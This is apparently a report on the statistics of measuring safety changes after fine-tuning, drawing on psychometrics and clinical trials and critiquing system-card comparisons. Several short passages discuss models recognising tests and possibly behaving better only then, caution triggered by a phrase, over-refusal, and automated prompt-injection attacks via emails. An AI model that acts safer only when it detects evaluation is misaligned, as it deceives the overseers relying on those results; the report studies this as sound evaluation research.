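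The comparison with human testing is imperfect because safety tests have far more prompts than models, whereas tests for humans usually have far more test-takers than items. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed 192 models and 5,255 prompts in what they describe as the largest psychometric analysis of safety tests so far. To check how stable their estimates were, they split the models in half and used one half to pick the 25 AdvBench prompts that best separated safer models from less safe ones. In the other half, those prompts kept only 28% of their estimated power to separate models. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised this to 68%. A developer who fine-tunes one model has only two models to compare, and one is derived from the other.

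The prompts were also written or selected by someone, so they are not a random sample from a defined population. Most are very easy for current models, and *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes this ceiling effect as substantial. In the usual statistical model, a prompt's information is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a safe response. A prompt that a model fails 1% of the time therefore provides about 1/25 as much information as one it fails half the time.

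### Reliability and the standard error of measurement

Classical test theory treats each observed score as a true score plus random error. The true score is the average that a person (or model) would get over many repetitions. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance).

The *standard error of measurement* is the typical spread of repeated measurements of something that has not changed:

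standard error of measurement = standard deviation of observed scores × √(1 − reliability).

Williams and Zimmerman (1996) point out in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* that reliability is a property of the scores in a particular population, not of the test itself. Suppose a safety test has a standard error of measurement of 0.8 percentage points. If the true harmful-response rates of a varied group of models have a standard deviation of 8 points, the reliability is 64 / (64 + 0.64), or 0.99. In a group of similar models with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the reliability is 0.5, although the test measures each model just as precisely.

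Reliability can also mislead researchers who use it to assess judges, because it depends on how much the answers vary in quality as well as on the judge's errors. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) interprets a reliability of 0.7 as meaning that 70% of the variance reflects true differences in quality. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) objects to treating a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't judge. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers, written so that the correct marks were known, against ten-point checklists. A common reliability coefficient was 0.5223 for Haiku's marks, 4.7% of which were wrong, and 0.5231 for the correct marks, so even the correct marks fell below 0.7. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient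 from 0.01 to 0.68.

### The reliable change index

Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed dividing a patient's change by the amount of change that measurement error alone would typically produce:

reliable change index = change / (√2 × standard error of measurement).

The √2 is there because both scores contain error, and the variances of independent errors add. Without a real change, the index would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

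In Jacobson and Truax's example, a client's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 on a test with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80. The standard error of measurement is 7.5 × √0.20 = 3.35, so the index is 15 / 4.74 = 3.16, and the change is reliable. They also ask whether the client has ended up closer to the healthy average of 60 than to the patients' average of 40, and at 47.5 the client has not. A harmful-response rate can likewise fall reliably and still be too high.

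If the standard error of measurement in the running example is 0.8 points, the index is 1.75 / 1.13 = 1.55. This is below 1.96, so the drop could be measurement error. A reliable drop would have to exceed 2.2 points, which would require the fine-tuned model to give at most three harmful responses instead of five.

The result depends on what counts as error. *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* gives a version of the index with separate standard errors before and after fine-tuning, which suits harmful-response rates because the error shrinks as the rate falls. Using the standard errors calculated earlier for the drop, the index is 1.72 when each model gets separate prompts (standard error 1.02 points) and 2.1 when both get the same prompts (0.83 points). Both figures ignore errors by the judge, whereas the assumed 0.8 allows for them.

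The most direct way to estimate the standard error of measurement is to test the unchanged baseline model repeatedly and calculate the standard deviation of its harmful-response rates. Five runs are too few, because if their standard deviation is 0.8 points, the 95% interval for the true value is about 0.5 to 2.3 points. With twenty runs and the same standard deviation, the interval narrows to about 0.6 to 1.2 points. Repeating the test with the same prompts and judge captures only the randomness in the responses and in the judge's labels.

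One shortcut is to estimate reliability from how well the items agree with each other in a single sitting. In simulations with no true average change, Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices*, found that the index flagged 14% to 30% of people in groups of 25 with normally distributed scores, when they had expected about 5%. They suggest that such false positives come partly from this shortcut, which tends to give a higher reliability than testing people twice and so makes the standard error too small.

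### Changes hidden in a small average gain

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the index to successive versions of two small open models, treating each question as a patient. Each version answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Accuracy rose from 44.9% with Qwen 2.5 to 47.7% with Qwen 3. By the index, 306 questions reliably improved and 254 reliably got worse. More law questions got worse than improved.

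The index was too lenient for some of these questions. Cacioli used one standard error for all of them, so any change of two or more correct answers out of ten counted as reliable. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, chance produces a change that large about 50% of the time. Still, the median shift among the changed Qwen questions was nine answers out of ten, so most of the changes can't be noise. The results for the Llama models are harder to use because the counts conflict. One part of the paper reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, while another reports only 426 changed questions in total.

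The same analysis could show whether the model has become more dangerous on some prompts even though its overall harmful-response rate fell. In the running example, two prompts drew harmful responses only after fine-tuning. Evaluators should sample at least ten new responses to each of these prompts from each model, and compare only the new responses to avoid regression to the mean.

### Why differences are less reliable than scores

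Suppose a research group fine-tunes many models and measures each one before and after. The scores have equal variances and a reliability of 0.9 on both occasions, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8. The reliability of the differences is

(0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

If each set of scores has a variance of 1, 0.1 of that variance is error. The differences have a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, of which 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 is error. Subtraction removes most of the true variance, because models that were safer before fine-tuning tend to be safer afterward, but the error from both measurements remains.

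Many psychometricians concluded from this formula that difference scores were of little use. Williams and Zimmerman reply that equal variances are the worst case. If fine-tuning halved the standard deviation of the scores and left the other figures unchanged, the differences would have a reliability of 0.72. If the variances stayed equal but the errors before and after had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both tests used the same prompts, the error variance of the differences would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. With the same true scores, the reliability would rise to 0.67.

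A developer can detect an improvement in one model even when the differences across models have a reliability of zero. Suppose fine-tuning lowers every model's harmful response rate by exactly 2 percentage points. The true improvements don't vary between models, so the measured differences have a reliability of zero. But if each measured drop has a standard error of 0.5 points, a 2-point drop is four standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence that the model improved.

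*Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences* (1993) explains the paradox. Reliability depends on the ratio of true variance to error variance, while statistical power depends on their absolute sizes. Lord (1958) had already argued in *The Utilization of Unreliable Difference Scores* that a difference with very low reliability can be quite useful. *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power* (1989) cautions that unreliable scores before and after still weaken a test of the difference. Low reliability of the differences is mainly a problem for judging which of several models improved most.

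### Splitting the error by source

The standard error of measurement combines all errors into one number, so it doesn't show how to reduce them. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the error into parts from raters, items and occasions, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. Testers estimate how much variance comes from each source, calculate how precise other designs would be, and then add repetitions where they help most.

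For a safety test, we can write

measured rate = average + model + judge + prompts + (judge × prompts) + (model × judge) + (model × prompts) + chance in the responses.

The "judge" term is the judge's general strictness. The "model × judge" term is any extra strictness or leniency toward one model. If the developer uses the same judge and prompts for both models, subtracting one model's rate from the other's cancels every term that doesn't involve the model or its responses.

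If a strict judge adds one percentage point to both rates in the running example, the measured drop stays at 1.75 points. If the judge adds a point only to the baseline model's rate, the measured drop grows to 2.75 points, and testing more prompts can't remove this error.

With n prompts, J judges and K responses per prompt, the variance of the drop is approximately

2 × [σ²_model×prompt / n + σ²_model×judge / J + σ²_response / (n × K)].

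In this example, the assumed variances are 48 for model × prompt, 0.3 for model × judge and 90 for responses, in squared percentage points. A model × judge variance of 0.3 means that a judge typically shifts a particular model's rate by about 0.55 points. Including the model × judge term in the formula raises the standard error of the drop from the earlier paired value of 0.83 points to 1.14 points, which corresponds to the standard error of measurement of 0.8 points assumed above.

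| Design | Labels per model | Standard error of the drop | Smallest reliable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, 1 judge, 1 response | 400 | 1.14 points | 2.2 points |
| 400 prompts, 1 judge, 10 responses | 4,000 | 0.94 points | 1.8 points |
| 400 prompts, 3 judges, 1 response | 1,200 | 0.94 points | 1.8 points |
| 4,000 prompts, 1 judge, 1 response | 4,000 | 0.82 points | 1.6 points |
| 1,200 prompts, 3 judges, 1 response | 3,600 | 0.66 points | 1.3 points |
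| Unlimited prompts, 1 judge | Unlimited | 0.77 points | 1.5 points |

Using three judges reduces the standard error as much as sampling ten responses per prompt, and it requires less than a third as many labels. With one judge, the standard error can't fall below 0.77 points, no matter how many prompts the developer adds.

These projections are optimistic if the judges share errors, as those in the panels described earlier did. The variances also depend on the harmful-response rate, so estimates from a model that responds harmfully to 20% of prompts don't apply to one that does so for 2%. A developer can roughly estimate the model × judge term by calculating the drop separately for each judge and seeing how much it varies.

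In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) estimated these terms for general quality scores, using about 350,000 judgments. Nine judges scored responses from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand's "minimum detectable difference" is 1.96 × √2 × the error, the same threshold as in the reliable change index. With one judge and the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of chat models, this threshold was 0.54 points. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand recovered from published papers were smaller, with a median of 0.17 points.

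This comparison may be too strict for papers that measured one model before and after a change. A judge probably treats two versions of the same model more alike than two unrelated systems, which would make the model × judge term smaller. The term also depends on what the judge is asked. When Anand asked judges which of two responses was better, the term was almost zero, but systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their response came first.

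Anand also generated extra sets of responses from 12 unchanged systems, so any measured difference between the sets had to be error. A developer can run the same check by comparing two sets of responses from the baseline model.

The best evidence on safety labels comes from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). Three judges labelled 141 responses by four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. General differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the error variance in the estimated safe rate, disagreements about particular responses for 16.7%, and differences in how the judges responded to the judge prompt's wording for 12.4%. Messing projected that using three judges with three prompts each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge with one prompt. Adding two more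 prompts and eight repetitions would raise the cost to 120 times that of one judge with one prompt and reduce the error by only another 5%.

Messing was estimating a single rate, so a judge's general strictness counted as error. If the same judges scored the model before and after fine-tuning, the 43.8% due to strictness would cancel out of the measured drop, so adding judges would help less than these figures suggest. Some of the 16.7% would cancel too, but we can't tell how much from the published split because it combines a judge's reaction to a prompt with its reaction to the model that responded.

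### Whether the test still measures the same thing

All these calculations assume *measurement invariance*, which means that two equally safe models have the same probability of a harmful label on every prompt. If fine-tuning breaks this condition, the scores before and after are not on the same scale, and repeating the test won't fix that. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that we can't assume invariance between models fine-tuned on different data. Its example is a model trained to do better on legal questions, whose higher score on a broad test would not show greater "general intelligence".

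A change in answer format can break invariance. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, asked five small models to reason before answering multiple-choice science questions, but kept a scorer that read only the first character of each response. Measured accuracy fell by 72–88%. Searching the same responses for the final answer recovered 94% of the loss on average. Fine-tuning that taught a model to reason first could produce the same false drop in accuracy.

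Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, makes the condition precise. The probability of a safe label on prompt j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θ − bⱼ))),

where θ is the model's level of safety, bⱼ is the prompt's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Invariance means that a and b are the same before and after fine-tuning. If the judge became more lenient in a way that lowered every b by the same amount, the labels would look exactly as if θ had risen. The test results alone can reveal only uneven changes.

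Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used system prompts to make models extremely cautious during testing, then looked for models that failed easy prompts while passing hard ones. This check flagged 90% of cases in which the caution applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, and 97% in which it applied only after a trigger phrase, with a false-positive rate of 10%. When the caution applied to every prompt, the check flagged only 35% of cases. Comparing θ with the model's earlier value caught 84% of those cases, but a shift in θ doesn't show why the model's behavior changed.

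Even when a and b stay fixed, θ may not measure what the developer means by safety. Models that scored higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to score lower on a test that rewards answering harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore say that HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure "refusal strictness", which also rises when a model refuses harmless requests.

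## What do clinical trials require before calling a change an improvement?

Measurement error is only one reason a patient can look better after treatment. Some patients would have recovered anyway, hopeful doctors may rate them generously, and researchers who measure ten outcomes can report the one that went well. Clinical trials have a safeguard against each of these errors. Kaur traces the modern rules to drug disasters such as thalidomide, in which drugs were approved on the basis of small trials that observed no side effects. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist that leading medical journals ask researchers to follow, covers most of the safeguards below.

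### A control tested at the same time

A concurrent control is a group that goes through the trial at the same time as the treated patients but doesn't receive the treatment. Comparing the two groups keeps researchers from mistaking a change in measurement or surroundings for an effect of the treatment. For fine-tuning, the control is the baseline model, rerun at the same time as the fine-tuned model with the same prompts, settings and judge.

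Two of OpenAI's system cards show why this is needed. In May 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Instant a score of 0.827 for hate, which means that 17.3% of its responses broke the policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card, gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 0.982, a failure rate of 1.8%, and gives GPT-5.5 Instant a new score of 1.000. The newer model therefore did slightly worse when the two were tested side by side, although comparing its score with the one from May would suggest a 90% reduction in failures. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

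Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give a second example in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They simulated deployment by having a model rewrite the last response in real ChatGPT conversations. In this simulation, GPT-5.2 produced harassment in 29.2 of every 100,000 responses. That was 59% below GPT-5.1's rate in actual use (70.4), but only 15% below GPT-5.1's rate in the same simulation (34.2). After release, the actual reduction was 20%.

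In its July card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI therefore compares one simulation with another. The card's benchmark table is less consistent. GPT-5.5's scores differ from those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, in every category except extremism, and its hate score rises from 0.868 to 1.000. The scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 match April's to three decimal places. Apparently OpenAI retested only GPT-5.5, which would make it the only concurrent control in the table.

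Rerunning the baseline doesn't show which part of the training caused a change. Surgeons faced the same problem with keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, since patients might have felt better simply from having an operation. In a 2002 trial, Moseley and colleagues gave some patients only skin incisions, and these patients did as well as those who had real surgery. The equivalent for fine-tuning is a sham run, which trains a copy of the baseline with the same settings on the same number of examples, similar in length and format but without safety content. If a sham run in the running example gave 9 harmful responses, three of the seven that disappeared could be explained without safety training. The safety content could explain at most the fall from 9 to 5, and a single sham run would leave even that uncertain.

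### Hiding which model wrote each response

Assessors who know which patients got the new treatment tend to see more improvement in them. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) reviewed 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same yes-or-no outcome. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's effect, by 36% on average.

For a safety test, someone should shuffle the two models' responses together and remove the model names before reviewers read them. Reviewers may still recognize a model by its style, so it helps to ask them afterward to guess which model wrote each response. Blinding removes the effect of reviewers' expectations, but not their preference for a particular style of refusal.

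Blinding matters most when someone reviews a surprising result. GPT-5.5's April score for hate, 0.868, was below GPT-5.4's 0.943. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the lower score came from requests to translate text with disallowed content, which its policies permit. That may well be right, but the card doesn't mention a similar review of GPT-5.4's failures. If some of those were also permitted translations, GPT-5.4's score should have been higher too. A fair review covers the flagged responses of both models, without the reviewers knowing which model wrote each one.

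Trials also try to keep patients from knowing which treatment they received, because people behave differently when they know. A model may likewise behave differently when it detects a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. Those tests covered coding, mathematics and misbehavior by AI agents, so the figure may not apply to lists of harmful requests. Still, if a fine-tuned model gave fewer harmful responses only when it detected a test, the measured rate would fall with no benefit to users.

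### One main outcome, named in advance

Under CONSORT, researchers should define a primary outcome before the trial, including how and when they will measure it, and report any later change. Otherwise, they could choose whichever outcome happened to improve.

Suppose a developer tests eight categories of harm, each at the 5% level, and fine-tuning has changed nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

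1 − 0.95^8 = 34%.

About half of these errors would make the fine-tuned model look safer, so the chance of at least one false *improvement* is about 18%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by eight and requires p < 0.00625 in each category. An exact McNemar test then requires at least nine discordant prompts instead of six, even if they all favor the same model.

Whether to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. In July, OpenAI compared simulated rates of disallowed content at a significance level of 0.1, without correcting for the number of categories. With ten independent categories and no real change, that rule could produce at least one false finding up to 65% of the time. The rule is reasonable for spotting possible deterioration, where a false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation and a miss could hurt users, but it is a weak basis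 for announcing an improvement. OpenAI found one deterioration, in disallowed sexual content, and one improvement, in disallowed responses about mental health.

Alternatively, a study can make one overall number the primary outcome and report every category as secondary. Williams and colleagues did something similar when they tested whether their simulation predicted harm better than OpenAI's benchmark. Before GPT-5.4's release, they registered their hypotheses, the statistical tests and a score averaged over all categories. They then updated the predictions before anyone on the team had seen the results. The p-value for the comparison with the benchmark was 0.006, but it rose to 0.047 when they fixed a mistake in how they had calculated the benchmark's predictions. Because they made this correction after seeing the results, they declined to call the finding confirmatory, although the p-value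 was still below 0.05. They also reported that the simulation had not beaten the simpler prediction that rates would stay the same.

For the running example, a one-paragraph plan would be enough to specify the 400 prompts, the judge and its prompt, one response per prompt, the overall harmful-response rate as the primary outcome, and the exact McNemar test. The developer could still explore the categories after the planned analysis, as long as readers know that this came second.

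### Responses that never got a verdict

Patients who drop out of a trial are often the ones who did badly, so leaving them out can make a treatment look better than it is. Researchers therefore usually analyze all patients in the group they were assigned to and handle missing results by a rule set beforehand.

In a safety test, a result can go missing because the response is incoherent, the model hits a length limit, or the judge's verdict is unreadable. Suppose the judge returns no readable verdict on ten of the fine-tuned model's 400 responses. Dropping them gives 5 harmful responses out of 390, or 1.28%, which is almost the same as the 1.25% from counting all ten as harmless. But if all ten were harmful, the rate would be 15 out of 400, or 3.75%, which is above the baseline's 3%, so the missing verdicts make the direction of the change uncertain.

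A workable rule for missing verdicts is to rerun the judge up to twice for either model, then have a person label any responses that still have no verdict. Incoherent responses need their own category, with the count reported for each model. They are usually harmless, but a model that has become incoherent has not learned to handle dangerous requests. The developer should also report the result with every missing verdict counted as harmful for the fine-tuned model and harmless for the baseline. If the fine-tuned model still shows an improvement, the missing verdicts don't affect the conclusion.

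The upper limit on a success rate also depends on what counts as one independent trial. In September, OpenAI tested dots, its always-on agents, against an automated attacker that kept refining malicious emails. None of the attacker's 2,638 "valid" attempts, made in 100 chains, succeeded. The card doesn't say how many attempts were invalid. By the rule of three, 2,638 independent attempts would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.11% per attempt. But each attempt built on the one before, and Kaur argues that the independent trial in such a test is the whole campaign. Counting each chain as one trial gives an upper limit of 3% per chain.

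### Deciding what size of change matters

With enough patients, a trial can find a statistically significant difference that no patient would notice. Trial designers therefore first decide the smallest difference that would matter, then choose a sample size that can detect it. That difference depends on the outcome's severity and the treatment's costs, so designers can't set it from statistics alone.

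OpenAI's July simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and the increase was significant. OpenAI decided that the absolute rate was still low and that the model met its safety bar. An extra 20 responses per 100,000 may be acceptable, but OpenAI didn't state the bar as a number in the card, so readers can't tell whether a rise to 0.1% would have stopped the release.

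Kaur recommends fixing the minimum detectable effect in advance and suggests basing the required strength of evidence on how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a release unnecessarily. A developer who initially considers the unsafe and acceptable rates of harmful responses equally likely should release the model only if the evidence lowers the odds of the unsafe rate to 1 to 100. If the unsafe rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, this takes 915 prompts without a single harmful response. If both rates are ten times lower, it takes 9,204. The ratio of 100 is a judgment, but publishing it lets readers dispute it.

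### "Comparable" is not the same as equally safe

Developers often want to show that a model is still as safe as before, rather than safer, when they fine-tune it for something else, such as writing better code. Clinical trials test such claims with a non-inferiority design. Researchers choose a margin, the largest worsening they would accept, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between treatments. They conclude that the new treatment is non-inferior only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin.

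In the May card, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant on its Production Benchmarks, using an exact paired McNemar test in each category. The card describes GPT-5.5 Instant as "comparable (i.e., not statistically significantly different)" in every category except gore and sexual content.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change in points | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
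| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | −16.4 | Yes |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | −7.7 | No |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | −5.7 | No |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | −5.1 | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | −3.5 | No |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.6 | No |
| Violent illicit behavior | 0.925 | 0.934 | +0.9 | No |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 0.927 | 0.957 | +3.0 | No |

The fall in hate is larger than the fall in sexual content, but only the fall in sexual content is statistically significant, probably because the hate category has fewer prompts. A non-significant result is compatible with no difference, but if the test is small, it can also be compatible with a large difference.

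The card doesn't give the category sizes, but its results imply the size of the extremism set if each prompt counts once. GPT-5.3 Instant failed none of the prompts, so every failure by GPT-5.5 Instant was on a discordant prompt. Six such failures would have made the difference significant, so there were at most five. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.981 on the same set. Only a set of 53 prompts, with three failures by GPT-5.5 Instant, fits these results.

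GPT-5.5 Instant failed three of the 53 prompts and its predecessor failed none, which gives a p-value of 0.25. A 95% interval for the change (Tango's score interval, which suits small paired samples) runs from an improvement of 1.5 points to a worsening of 15.4 points. If GPT-5.5 Instant truly failed on 5.7% of such prompts and its predecessor on none, this test would detect the difference only about 8% of the time. Even if GPT-5.5 Instant had also passed all 53 prompts, the interval would have extended to a worsening of 6.8 points, so no score on this set could have established non-inferiority with a 5-point margin.

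We can't tell from the hate scores exactly how many prompts were used, but a fall of 7.7 points would have been statistically significant with more than about 200. Suppose there were 104 prompts, and failures rose from 10 to 18 because 14 new failures appeared and 6 earlier ones disappeared. The p-value would be 0.12, and the confidence interval would run from an improvement of about 1 point to a worsening of 16. The results in the two categories don't show that GPT-5.5 Instant is less safe than GPT-5.3 Instant, but they don't rule it out either, although the word "comparable" suggests that they do.

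The number of prompts needed to show non-inferiority, if the two models really are equally safe, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share of discordant prompts) / margin².

This gives an 80% chance of success.

| Margin | 5% of prompts discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| 5 points | 160 | 310 | 630 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
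| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,840 | 15,680 |

A few hundred prompts per category would therefore be enough for a 5-point margin on a test as hard as the Production Benchmarks. That margin would be far too wide for a model that fails on 3% of prompts, because its failure rate could rise to nearly 8% and the model would still pass. In the running example, where 2.75% of prompts are discordant, a 1-point margin would require about 2,160 prompts.

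The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on non-inferiority trials suggests basing the margin on how much the existing treatment improves on a placebo and how much of that benefit the new treatment must keep. Suppose a model fails on 40% of prompts without safety training and the current version fails on 10%, a benefit of 30 percentage points. Heart-drug trials often require a new drug to keep at least half the benefit, which here would allow the failure rate to rise by 15 points. Requiring the new version to keep 90% gives a margin of 3 points, and the test would need about 870 prompts if 10% are discordant, meaning that only one of the two versions being compared fails.

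Careless measurement is especially dangerous in this design because judge errors shrink the measured difference between two models, which makes an improvement harder to show but non-inferiority easier. With the MLCommons judge discussed earlier, which flagged more than a third of safe responses, a true worsening of 10 points would be measured as only 4.6. The developer therefore needs to show that the test can detect a bad model. One way is to include a positive control, such as a version with some of its safety training removed, and check that it clearly fails. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build reference models that could be used this way but almost never report how often their tests detect them.

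The May card is better than most, despite its use of "comparable". OpenAI names its test, uses the pairing, defines "comparable", and publishes the scores that got worse along with those that improved. It also explains which extra safeguards apply to sexual content and gore. The card mainly lacks counts. CONSORT's 2004 extension on harms lists reporting significance without exact numbers of events as a common poor practice. If each row included the number of prompts and the two discordant counts, readers could calculate every interval.

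OpenAI's newer cards mostly keep the same practice. In August, OpenAI again defined "comparably" as no statistically significant difference. In new tests for users under 18, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.808 on eating disorders, compared with 0.635 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, and the card reports no significant differences. A 17-point loss might therefore also be reported as not significant. The September card for GPT-6 Astra describes a decline on hateful images as not significant, but it also gives 95% confidence intervals for OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, which is an advance.

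Repeatedly comparing each model with the previous one carries another risk, which trial statisticians call biocreep. If each of five releases is 4 points worse than the last, all five pass a 5-point margin, but the fifth is 20 points worse than the starting model. Including the same older model in every test prevents this. The August table includes GPT-5.3 Instant. On the revised test, it and the original GPT-5.5 Instant both score 1.000 for hate, and they differ by 1.8 points on extremism, which is one prompt out of 53. The gore score still drops, from 0.812 to 0.604.

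### When the benchmark stands in for harm

Trials often measure a surrogate, something quicker to observe than the outcome patients care about. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predict sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but 63 of 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

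A refusal on a benchmark is a surrogate for less harm in use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) confirms that the company uses its challenging prompts in launch decisions, so it matters how well results on those prompts predict what happens after launch. Williams and colleagues compared the two across three releases of OpenAI's Thinking models.

| Category and release | Failures on challenging prompts | Violations per 100,000 responses in use |
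|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.1% to 5.7% | 17.8 to 39.0 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.8 to 4.6 |

The rate in use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The challenging prompts predicted the direction correctly in seven of them, and simulated deployment did so in 12. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so they were right in seven of the ten cases where they predicted a direction. Ten cases are too few to distinguish a fairly good surrogate from random guessing. The extremism figures are also imprecise, because GPT-5.2's rate comes from only about two violations in 200,000 conversations.

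The rate of harmful responses in actual use is closer to what matters, but it is still a surrogate, because an automated grader labels the responses and nobody observes whether a user came to harm. The rate also changes with the mix of requests.

When simulated tests and online experiments disagree, a developer may favor the more reassuring result. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, scoring 0.901 against 0.967. OpenAI reports no increase in undesirable responses during online experiments and plans to investigate the discrepancy. The online result is reassuring only if the experiments were large enough to detect an increase, but the system card gives no numbers for them.

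### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Testing a language model doesn't require some of the measures that make clinical trials expensive. A patient can't take both the drug and the placebo from exactly the same starting point, so researchers randomize large groups to make them alike on average. A developer can copy the baseline model, train one copy and give both the same prompts. The practical and ethical reasons for omitting a control group in medicine also rarely apply, because nobody has to go without treatment and a sham training run requires only extra computing time and grading.

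In other ways, a safety test is weaker than a trial of the same apparent size. A trial with 400 treated patients measures 400 separate responses to the treatment. A test with 400 prompts measures one fine-tuned model 400 times, so for a claim about the training method, it resembles a trial with one treated patient. A safety test also doesn't include the people a harmful response might hurt, whereas a trial's patients are the people the treatment is meant to help, and researchers can follow them for years to see whether it helped.

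## What should a before-and-after safety report contain?

When Beyer and colleagues rechecked the published comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they had to estimate the counts by measuring pixels in a chart. They estimated that o1 properly answered 232 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and Claude answered 222. Because they had only the totals, they had to treat the models as if each had received separate prompts, which gave a p-value of 0.12. A paired test could give anything from 0.002, if Claude also failed on all 18 prompts that o1 failed on, to about 0.18, if the models had no failures in common. Readers could have calculated the paired p-value if the comparison had included the two discordant counts, which are the number of prompts only o1 failed on and the number only Claude failed on.

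### What existing proposals cover

Beyer and colleagues recommend that safety researchers use larger, fixed prompt sets, label responses with several popular judges, check about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defense, and always report over-refusal alongside harm. Miller recommends reporting a standard error and the number of questions with every score, reporting a paired difference and its confidence interval for every comparison, and doing a power calculation before the test. Miller also adjusts standard errors for groups of related questions, which tripled the standard error on one reading test.

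Both proposals include error bars and sampling several responses at a realistic temperature instead of one at temperature zero. But neither specifically addresses harmful-response rates of 1–3%. Miller's advice that new tests have at least 1,000 questions comes from an example that aims to detect a 3-point difference. A model that starts at 3% would have to stop giving harmful responses entirely to improve that much. Miller also assumes the labels are correct, as Lee and colleagues point out. At these rates, a hand check of 100 responses would include only about one to three harmful ones. Neither proposal covers variation between training runs or regression to the mean.

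NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), official guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends power analysis, using the same graders for every model, and checking those graders against human labels. It builds on NIST's draft US guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026. But the network's document mainly covers capability tests and excludes refusal testing and the interpretation of results.

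Chouldechova and colleagues say researchers should report the judge's performance separately for each model. In their example, two models both respond harmfully half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates of harmful responses are 46% and 60%.

A single agreement figure also doesn't show how often the judge flags safe responses as harmful. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the judge agreed with clinicians on 88.8% of a sample, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.73. Those figures are consistent with a specificity (the share of safe responses judged safe) anywhere from about 85% to 100%, depending on whether the disagreements were false flags or missed harm. At 85%, if 1% of a model's responses were harmful, false flags would far outnumber true ones.

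### A reporting standard

The standard below combines these proposals with the safeguards from psychometrics and clinical trials. The last column applies it to a redesigned version of the running example.

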